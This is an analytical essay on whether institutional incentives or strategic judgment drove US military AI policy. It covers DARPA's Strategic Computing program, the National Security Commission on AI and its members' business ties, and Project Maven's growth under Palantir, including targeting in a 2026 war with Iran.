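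On the four tests, the program's start fits institutional incentives fairly well, since DARPA would gain from the money and its director promoted the threat that helped secure it. The program's end fits them poorly, because Schwartz changed course when the evidence about AI changed, even though this hurt some projects in his own office without threatening the office's existence. Informed outsiders were divided, and most American AI researchers had a stake in the program because DARPA paid for much of their work. A small group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argued at the time that the plan relied too much on unreliable machines in war. Political direction may have helped, since the Reagan administration was raising military spending generally, but Roland and Shiman write that the initiative came from inside DARPA.

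Japan, unlike China today, was an American ally as well as a commercial competitor. Losing to it would have reduced American income and prestige, but would not have given the new technology to an expected enemy. The technology was also much weaker than current AI. Strategic Computing ended largely because the machines could not do what DARPA had promised. An official who expects current AI to fail in the same way would have to ignore how widely people already use it.

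American AI research also depends less on Pentagon money than it did in the 1980s. DARPA was a dominant funder then, so one skeptical office head could slow much of the field by refusing to renew contracts. A Pentagon official who lost faith in AI today could cancel military projects, but privately funded laboratories would keep training new models.

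## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 private companies employed many of America's leading AI researchers, and Congress turned to them for advice on AI in defense. That year's defense policy act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary independent body of 15 members. Its final report, published in March 2021, made a detailed official case for faster AI.

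Congress had largely set the commission's direction in advance. NSCAI (2020) summarized the law in an internal presentation as requiring members to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The act also told them to examine ethical concerns and the risks of military use, but a member who thought AI was developing too quickly would have had to dispute the assignment itself. The commission's support for faster AI therefore partly reflects political direction from Congress, as well as from the president who signed the act.

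Hardly anyone in Washington was proposing to slow private AI laboratories at the time, so the commission's work is mainly evidence about AI adoption and funding. Its members came closest to discussing restraint when they considered a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Who the commissioners were

The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member each, for a total of 12. The defense secretary chose two more and the commerce secretary chose one, according to NSCAI's website. The positions and business ties in the table come mostly from NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*.

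| Commissioner | Main position | Chosen by | Business tie to government AI or defense work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | House Intelligence | Cloud services |
| Andrew Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | House Energy and Commerce | Cloud services |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | House Armed Services | Cloud services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | Defense secretary | Cloud services |
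| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Co-founder, Schmidt Futures; former head of Google | House Armed Services | AI and defense investments |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Owner, TeamWork; former deputy defense secretary | Senate Armed Services | Defense consulting |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce secretary | Venture capital; director of Maxar, a satellite company |
| Katharina McFarland | Chair of an Army research board | Senate Armed Services | Director of the contractor SAIC; adviser to Raytheon's missile division |
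| Christopher Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Senate Intelligence | Invests in technology for intelligence agencies |
| William Mark | Division head, SRI International | Defense secretary | Contract research and licensing |
| Steve Chien | Scientist, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | House Intelligence | None listed |
| Mignon Clyburn | Consultant; former communications regulator | House Energy and Commerce | None listed |
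| Kenneth Ford | Head of a nonprofit research institute | Senate Commerce | None listed |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Senate Commerce | None listed |
| Jason Matheny | Director of a Georgetown University think tank | Senate Intelligence | None listed |

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sold or hoped to sell cloud and AI services to the government. Including investors, contractors and consultants raises the count to ten. The Pentagon chose only one of the four cloud executives. Two Republicans and a Democrat in Congress chose the other three, so the agencies were not solely responsible for industry's large share of the seats.

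Inside Defense reported that Oracle and Amazon were in court over a Pentagon cloud program when their executives joined the commission. Their rivalry was a weaker check than the rivalry among the military services during the missile gap. The two companies could fight over who won a contract, but both stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more cloud computing, so neither had a commercial reason to question the need for it.

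### Eric Schmidt's position

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman and technical adviser. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) listed Schmidt's financial interests, including an early and substantial investment in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and 20 percent of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Winters was not a neutral source, since he was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued the commission, but his list is specific enough to check.

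In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into a fund that invested in Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. Quartz reported the investment, which was found by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group also described a request for commission staff to help find people for Schmidt's personal meetings. Federal ethics rules barred him from using staff time for personal purposes.

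Schmidt's $17 million investment in Chinese AI doesn't clearly count against his sincerity, though critics treat it as hypocrisy. Someone who invests in Chinese AI presumably thinks it has good prospects, which is what Schmidt was telling Congress. The investment is harder to reconcile with his view that the same industry was a strategic danger, but $17 million is a small sum for a billionaire, and he may have given it little thought.

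### The argument about China

The members approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report* that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They added that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work went further and said China was already "an AI peer in many areas."

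The commissioners argued that drone swarms, missiles and automated hacking might come too fast for human operators to handle, so a military without AI would be helpless against one that had it. They warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. They also argued that advances in AI build on one another and favor whoever moves first. They therefore concluded that the government must spend much more, manage the competition from the White House and make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025.

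The claim about moving first matters most to any later argument against restraint, because it explains why a delay would be harmful. The commissioners assert it in their executive summary as something "we know," without arguing for it there. If a country that is behind can easily copy the leader's methods, being first is worth less, and a short delay might do little harm.

Schmidt and Work had firmer support for their argument about chips. They pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Relying on that plant was dangerous whether or not China was good at AI.

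### The budget requests

The commissioners put a dollar amount on most of their recommendations. The main amounts below come from NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* and the letter by Schmidt and Work, and the figure for existing defense spending comes from Army Times.

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Defense AI research and development | $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion |
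| Other federal AI research and development | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in fiscal 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 (partly overlaps with the line above) |
| Chip manufacturing and research | About $35 billion in total |
| Technology for intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year, fiscal 2022 to 2032 |
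| Science and technology education | $8.2 billion, once |

Federal Budget IQ (2021), a budget analysis service, put the total at more than $170 billion over several years and advised readers to view it as aspirational. Schmidt and Work expected to need more, and wrote of "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years."

The commission's proposals would have increased funding for defense AI research more than fivefold, as expected if agencies wanted bigger budgets. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges that agencies lent the commission civilian and military staff, which gave them some influence. But by 2026 civilian research would have received four times as much as defense research, an odd request if the Pentagon had written the proposals for its own benefit. The commissioners also urged the Pentagon to give up weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare,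 which the services rarely welcome.

The requests fit the interests of suppliers better than those of any one agency. Whoever received the research money would need computing power, and the commissioners proposed a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing. They also wanted a $100 million annual fund to help the Pentagon buy commercial AI for its business functions. Niskanen had expected suppliers to help a bureau raise demand in this way. But someone with no financial stake in Amazon who thought research would decide the competition might have made much the same requests.

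### Why the commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons

In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if the military designed and tested them properly and a human authorized their use. They opposed a global ban for several reasons. Countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because foreign inspectors would have to read the code inside a country's weapons. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If some allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

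The verification problem is the strongest of these points, because two drones can look identical from outside and differ only in their software. The prediction about China and Russia rests on weaker evidence. The commissioners cited mainly past conduct and the lack of published rules on weapons testing, and secrecy does not prove that a government would break a treaty. An article in East Asia Forum (2021) urged President Joe Biden to ignore the commission's advice and find a way to keep human judgment in war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that human rights and arms control groups also doubted that fully autonomous weapons could be trusted to comply with the law.

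The commissioners did not require verification for every commitment. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought the promises could still calm fears. By the same reasoning, an unverified promise about some autonomous weapons might also be worth having. One difference is that the nuclear pledge would have required no change in American policy, while a weapons ban would have taken away systems that the Pentagon wanted and contractors hoped to sell.

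The commissioners named evidence that would change their position, as people holding a strategic judgment should. They accepted that countries might one day regulate particular types of autonomous weapons if they could verify compliance, and they asked the government to develop the technical means to verify it. Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping later addressed the subject of the nuclear proposal, agreeing in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

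### What became law or policy

Congress began adopting the commission's ideas before the commission issued its final report. Lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the defense policy act for fiscal 2021, according to a former commission spokesperson quoted in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. The recommendations ranged from testing recruits for computational thinking to funding civilian AI research. The spokesperson also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department.

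No comparably clear count covers the commission's full term. In September 2021 it announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills," but most bills never become law, and the commission had every reason to count generously.

Some of the commission's largest recommendations became policy. In 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, more than the commission had asked for. That October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Netherlands and Japan later adopted related controls on equipment. Both steps were much as the commissioners had advised. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* traced Schmidt's part in the chip law and argued that his network of investments could benefit from it. But chipmakers had also lobbied for the money, and a shortage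 that stopped car factories had alarmed members of Congress, so the law might well have passed without him.

Proposals for new institutions did worse. Congress never created the digital service academy or the National Technology Foundation, though it approved a smaller technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation. Winters reported that the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2022, close to the $2 billion the commission recommended for that year. Later budgets fell far behind the commission's plan to double that funding each year. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, compared with the commission's target of $8 billion, though the two figures were counted somewhat differently.

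### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, then started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit, with money from a Schmidt family fund. SCSP could continue the commission's work without members appointed by Congress or the disclosure laws that apply to federal advisory bodies. Winters cites an early SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling."

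The organization publishes policy papers and runs the AI+ Expo, a Washington event that brings together technology firms and defense officials. Fortune (2025) reported that the second expo, in June 2025, drew job seekers and dignitaries and included panels about winning the "AI innovation race." According to the magazine, Schmidt saw AI, business and defense as a single contest between nations, and this view was increasingly the consensus.

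In March 2025, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* against a crash American program to build AI far beyond human ability, because they feared that China would respond with sabotage or worse. The paper still called for a strong American position in chips and military AI, but Schmidt's investments do not easily explain its main warning.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

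EPIC requested the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in 2019 after the commission did not comply. A federal court ordered the commission to release its records and open its meetings. Winters reports that the released papers included an outside group's presentation that framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. When EPIC requested Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure, the government withheld all of it. NSCAI's *Preface* describes the commissioners as committed to transparency. It lists five public sessions and more than 2,500 released pages but does not mention the court orders.

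In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. That December Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon had handled Schmidt's conflicts of interest as an adviser.

Defenders of the commission answer that the people who understand AI mostly work in the industry. Schmidt made a similar argument about regulation in a 2023 television interview, saying, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). This is a good reason to consult executives about what the technology can do, but a weaker reason to let them recommend how much the government should buy. The commission also had scientists, such as Chien, Ford and Matheny, who knew AI and did not work for a vendor.

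Members did disclose their holdings to government ethics officials, as defenders also point out, and those officials could spot a violation. But the public could not compare Schmidt's recommendations with his portfolio, and a member who follows every ethics rule can still have too much faith in a product that made them rich.

### Did members with less at stake disagree?

The best defense of the commission is that the five members without a listed business tie signed the same text as the cloud executives. If the executives had pushed through a plan that served only their firms, at least one of the others would probably have objected. Matheny's signature is especially useful evidence, because he had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction and had good reason to take dangerous technology seriously.

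This slightly favors strategic judgment over institutional incentives. The commissioners wrote by consensus, unlike the agencies behind the missile estimates, so the final text doesn't show any early disagreement. Four of the five also worked for universities or research organizations, which could have gained from $32 billion a year in civilian research. Clyburn, a former communications regulator, had the smallest apparent stake, but one commissioner's signature is weak evidence.

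The choice of commissioners had also narrowed the range of views before anyone voted. None of the 15 worked mainly for a civil liberties group or a campaign against autonomous weapons. EPIC asked for binding limits on the government's use of AI, but only as an outsider commenting on a draft. The commissioners also reached one of their main conclusions early. In their interim report of November 2019, about half a year after starting work, they made a robust government investment strategy one of their guiding principles (Breaking Defense, 2019). They may have been right, but the next 16 months of study mostly determined how much to spend.

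### The forecasts so far

The prediction that China could take the lead within a decade extends to 2031, so it is too early to call it false. Calling China an AI peer seems to overstate its position in the most advanced general-purpose models. By September 2024, the commission's successor saw "a strong U.S. advantage," which it credited to companies such as OpenAI and Google, but it warned that China was spending aggressively to catch up (SCSP, 2024). In late 2026, American laboratories still build the strongest models, though Chinese models are not far behind in some comparisons.

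The commissioners had said that China could overtake the United States "if current trends do not change," and they could reply that trends did change. But the civilian research budget, which they had wanted to double every year, never came close to their plan, and private companies paid for most of the American advance. The export controls, which the commission had recommended, probably helped to slow China. Its judgment about chips has therefore held up better than its belief that American leadership depended on a huge increase in federal research spending.

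In 2021 Schmidt and Work described China as a near-equal rival and asked for more federal money. Three years later SCSP described a strong American lead and again asked for more research money. A careful strategist might have made both requests, since a lead can disappear without investment. But the request did not shrink when the assessment of America's position improved, which counts somewhat against the idea that evidence about China was driving it.

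## Project Maven and the ties between agencies and AI firms

Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had already created Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, in April 2017, when he was deputy defense secretary. Maven began as a pilot that used AI to analyze drone video. Software that grew out of it now helps American forces choose and attack targets, and more than 100,000 people use it.

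Critics argue that officials who work closely with technology firms, or hope to work for them later, become enthusiastic about AI in general. Project Maven is a good case for examining this argument because several people moved between the program, the technology industry and the offices that oversee both. But Maven is an example of AI adoption, so even its complete success would not show that officials are right to oppose limits on frontier AI.

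### From drone video to artillery

American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded much more video than analysts could watch. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the new team to start with that problem, as part of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He wanted the team to add software to existing systems in 90-day rounds. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, told the department's news service that the software would initially look for 38 classes of objects.

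Work justified the project by the need to stay ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors." The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that the Pentagon worried most about a possible war with China. Officials therefore had a strategic reason for Maven before they had a large budget to defend or a powerful supplier to please. They presumably tested it on ISIS because they were fighting ISIS at the time.

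Google supplied image-recognition technology in Project Maven's first year. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and the company did not renew its contract, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. But Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025 and agreed in 2026 to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data, took on a growing share of the work after Google left. It had received about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund. Its relations with the military were not always friendly, and in 2016 it sued the government to win an Army contract.

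Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with combat. He found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested new versions of the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon while company engineers worked beside the soldiers. Probasco (2024) interviewed participants for *Building the Tech Coalition* and found that at least 21 companies had taken part.

The interests of Cukor's office do not explain this change of direction well. He worked for the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and Probasco found that turning Maven toward artillery took money from work that intelligence officials had planned. A theory that agencies maximize their budgets would have predicted that the intelligence office would keep the money. Some soldiers were also skeptical at first and said bluntly that the software didn't work. General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander, supported the project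 and judged it by how efficiently his troops could find targets. His role fits Stephen Rosen's account of how senior officers drive military innovation.

### What the software does

The current product, the Maven Smart System, shows information from many sources on one digital map. In 2024, U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the article, used to work at the Pentagon's AI center.

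Image-recognition programs scan satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. If a user selects the object, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley runs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. He said this work used to require eight or nine separate systems.

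In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to Maven. Users can question it in ordinary English, give it documents to analyze or ask it to look for patterns in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

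Most of Maven's steps from image to strike depend on image recognition and good data connections, which do not require the newest frontier models. Using Claude gave the program some stake in what the laboratories build next, but Maven could keep working with existing models if they paused development.

### Contract ceilings and users

The table shows how the program grew after Palantir won its main contract. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs operations in one region or operations of one kind.

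| Date | Contract or decision | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract worth up to $480 million | Thousands planned, at five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to $1.275 billion | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | None | About 50,000 |
| March 2026 | Order to make Maven a program of record | In use at every combatant command |
| September 2026 | None | More than 100,000 |

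The user figures come from *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (DefenseScoop, 2025), *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The exact ceiling comes from HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

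A ceiling is the most the government may order, and it may spend much less. When the Pentagon raised the Maven contract's ceiling in 2025, an Army official told DefenseScoop that the Army had not yet decided to buy anything more. Palantir also has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, but this is not another $10 billion for Maven. The agreement merged 75 existing contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

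The March 2026 order probably matters more than either ceiling because it gives Maven, as a program of record, its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Its supporters no longer have to find money for it every year. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for fiscal 2027. It had requested about $221 million for Project Maven for fiscal 2020, according to the Defense Department budget document *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*.

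All the user figures come from officials or Palantir, and they do not always agree. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a House committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users and urged Congress to provide more money, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But in May 2025 the admiral whose agency ran much of the program said it had just over 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January, which implies about 10,000 at the start of the year. Sankar may have been counting everyone with an account, but he was also asking for money and had an obvious reason to choose the larger number.

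NATO also acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Neither has a stake in the Pentagon's budget, so their purchases are some evidence that the software is useful, although allies also buy American systems so that their forces can work with American forces.

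### Operation Epic Fury

On February 28, 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley later said Maven had helped the military strike that many targets so quickly, and called such results "magic on the battlefield."

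Claude was part of the system during the war, though the Pentagon was moving to drop Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Its role is secret. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* traces the first report of its use to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

The number of targets struck is a poor measure of how much Maven helped. According to the Army, hundreds of the first targets were preplanned, so officers may have chosen them long before the war. The number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. CSIS wrote that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what was possible before Maven, but gave no calculation.

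| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first version identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy | Press report on early combat trials | No test data given |
| About 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war | Probasco, after interviews and a visit to an exercise | No test data given |
| Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and human analysts 84 percent | 18th Airborne Corps, in a 2024 Bloomberg report | None, but the claim is unflattering to the corps' own project |
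| American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House and Stanley | CSIS counted 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which roughly agrees |

The 80 percent figure appears in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took it from Defense One. The widely repeated comparison between 20 people and 2,000 is between an exercise and a real war, and nobody has published how the corps defined equal performance. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven worked in Iran.

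On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. But Klare also reports that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If so, the system may have contributed to the human error, because officers who have to approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice that a map is out of date.

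The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the Maven team had monitored its contracts properly but had not written down its procedures. The team then did so. The inspectors did not test whether the software identified targets accurately. In April 2025, congressional auditors found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for its larger effort to link sensors and weapons, which Maven is meant to support.

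Officials have publicized target counts and user numbers, which sound impressive, but have said little about error rates. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold some results from the public. At the September conference, James Mazol, a senior research official, announced that Maven had passed 100,000 users and also asked for money for secure data centers. The growth may be real, but an official trying to raise demand for a program would have chosen the same statistics.

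### How one supplier becomes hard to replace

Maven began with many competing companies. The contractor ECS Federal brought them in and dropped them as needed, and the Maven team sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. Palantir started as one of these suppliers and became the main provider of the user interface and workflow software. ECS then had to share its role as lead contractor with Palantir.

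That position was valuable because everything else connects to the screen. A military that wanted to replace Palantir would have to reconnect hundreds of data sources and retrain tens of thousands of people, perhaps during a war. An image-recognition program is easier to replace because users would still see the same map.

Contract rules can strengthen such a position. The Pentagon increasingly uses flexible agreements called Other Transactions, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. A company that completes a successful prototype under one of them can receive a production contract without competing again. HigherGov lists Palantir's 2024 contract as a "production follow-on" awarded without competition, but also labels it "full & open" in the same record. An earlier competition might explain the contradiction.

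Some companies worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a signed contract. Probasco takes this as evidence that they cared about the mission and not only money. Many employees surely did care about the mission, but a company may also accept losses now because it expects a large contract later, and Palantir's contract grew to more than $1 billion. Small startups could not afford to wait for a later contract, so the practice favored companies with plenty of cash.

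Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained in 2026 that the department had relied on a single supplier of language models, Anthropic, and promised that this would never happen again. Yet the March order gave Palantir's platform a more permanent place across the military. Palantir says its software can work with any company's models, which would let the Pentagon change model suppliers while still depending on Palantir.

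The case for using outside companies is still strong. The government would struggle to match what industry pays AI researchers. Air Force general Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said in OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018) that his team had found its solutions in industry, not in the Department of Defense. Companies could also improve the software every few months, while Pentagon purchases often take years. The government could reduce its dependence without writing the software itself, by owning its data in a form other companies can use and by paying for a second supplier.

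### Where Maven's leaders went

The later careers of Maven's founders do not clearly show officials rewarding a future employer. Robert Work left the Pentagon in July 2017 and joined the board of Raytheon, a missile maker, the next month. Raytheon was among the companies that worked on Maven, but Palantir gained far more from it. Jack Shanahan later led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, retired in 2020, and moved into think-tank and advisory work.

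Cukor was working at the bank J.P. Morgan when Manson met him in 2024 (Manson 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*). A bank pays well for AI experience but does not sell targeting software. He later joined TWG AI, which sells AI to financial firms in partnership with Palantir. That tie to Palantir came years after he left Maven, so critics would need evidence from his time there to show that it affected his choices.

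Stanley worked on Maven in the Pentagon, moved to Amazon Web Services, and returned in early 2026 to lead the CDAO, which soon took over the Maven Smart System. Amazon had been one of Maven's suppliers. Ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless an ethics officer approves, but they don't stop an official from promoting a different supplier. In March 2026 Stanley demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference, and Palantir put the video on YouTube.

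Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth seems to have changed his opinion of Maven after he changed jobs. As an intelligence officer for the Joint Chiefs, he reportedly asked Cukor whether the program was skipping steps in the targeting process. By September 2024 he led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, and was publicly praising it. This account needs caution because it comes from a secondhand summary, LLMBase's *Project Maven AI Targeting System Expands After Pentagon Leadership Shift*. If it is accurate, his new position could explain the change, but so could an honest response to evidence, since the software had improved in the meantime and he had learned more about it.

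### Executives in uniform and in office

People also enter government from industry. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary who ordered Maven's promotion to a program of record, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in defense contractors. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from the drone maker Anduril. The Pentagon's Defense Policy Board includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and a Palantir employee, Theo Wold. The Bulletin lists these ties but doesn't show that any of them changed a decision about Maven.

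Michael has been under secretary for research and engineering since May 2025, and the CDAO reports to him. He spent most of his career at technology startups. As Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, he raised billions of dollars and helped negotiate the sale of its Chinese business to a local rival. He also worked at the Pentagon as a White House Fellow under Defense Secretary Robert Gates, and later led an investment company that merged with the quantum computer maker D-Wave.

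Like other nominees who need Senate confirmation, Michael had to publicly disclose his holdings, though the forms give values only in broad ranges. The law bars officials from decisions that would affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver or an exemption. Selling shares removes that kind of conflict, but it doesn't change the outlook someone acquires over two decades in startups. That outlook may also help, because a person who has negotiated with software companies can probably tell when one is promising too much, and Michael had dealt with Chinese competition himself.

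In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their new unit, Detachment 201, was named after the web server code for "created". They skipped most of the usual training and were to advise on technology for about 120 hours a year.

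The Army said it would keep the four reservists away from work that could benefit them or their employers. That rule is easier to apply to contracts than to advice, because general advice to buy more AI helps every supplier, as was also true of advice from the commission's cloud executives. Sankar's case is especially awkward because he has also lobbied Congress for Maven funding and campaigned for looser purchasing rules. Still, the Army gets expert advice for very little money, and four reservists with no authority to buy anything probably matter less than Feinberg or Michael.

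### Counting the revolving door

Several organizations have tried to measure how many people move between government and its contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records in a 2021 study. For *Brass Parachutes* (2018), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, searched for former officials at the 20 largest contractors. William Hartung and Dillon Fisher followed the careers of the highest-ranking retired officers in *March of the Four-Stars* (2023), written for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy.

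| Study | Whom it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Former senior and purchasing officials at 14 large contractors in 2019 | About 1,700 |
| POGO | Former officials, officers and members or staff of Congress working as lobbyists, directors or executives | 645 cases in 2018 |
| Hartung and Fisher | Four-star generals and admirals who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 | 26 of 32 joined the arms industry |

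These studies cover the whole arms industry, including companies with little interest in AI. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), the anthropologist Roberto González looked specifically at technology firms. He reported that the government had awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company about $28 billion from 2018 to 2022. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into defense startups from 2021 through 2023.

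People also often cite González for the finding that at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials had moved into venture capital or private equity. The number appears to come from a December 2023 New York Times investigation, whose reporters looked for former officials working as executives or advisers at defense-related investors. It is a minimum because many funds do not publish their advisers. We also can't tell from it how common the move is, because nobody counted the officials who could have made it and didn't. Hartung and Fisher's result is more informative on this point because they began with everyone who had retired at that rank.

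A job at an investment fund may affect an official's incentives more than a job at a large contractor. Someone with a share in a startup can become rich if the Pentagon buys more AI, while a retired general on Raytheon's board receives a fee either way. Officials still in government who expect an offer from a fund may also have this incentive, though public records don't show what they expect.

None of these counts can show that the prospect of an industry job changed an official's views, because companies prefer to hire people who already like their products. Suppose that 50 of 100 officials strongly favor faster AI, and that companies hire 20 of those 50 but only 5 of the others. Then 80 percent of the officials who move to industry will have strongly favored faster AI, compared with 50 percent of all officials, even if no job offer changed anyone's mind. These numbers are invented, but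 some selection of this kind almost certainly happens.

An earlier GAO study, from 2008, came closer to measuring possible conflicts of interest. It found 2,435 former senior and purchasing officials at 52 contractors and estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts tied to their former offices. At least nine could have worked on contracts they had overseen. The study identified opportunities for favoritism but did not show that any had occurred.

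### Do future jobs change officials' decisions?

To find out, researchers need many similar decisions by officials whose later careers they can trace. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied such decisions at the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). They compared how examiners treated applications from companies that later hired them with how they treated other applications. Examiners have little control over which applications they receive, so they could not pick the best ones from a favorite company. They approved significantly more patents for their future employers, and were also more lenient toward other companies that might have hired them. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

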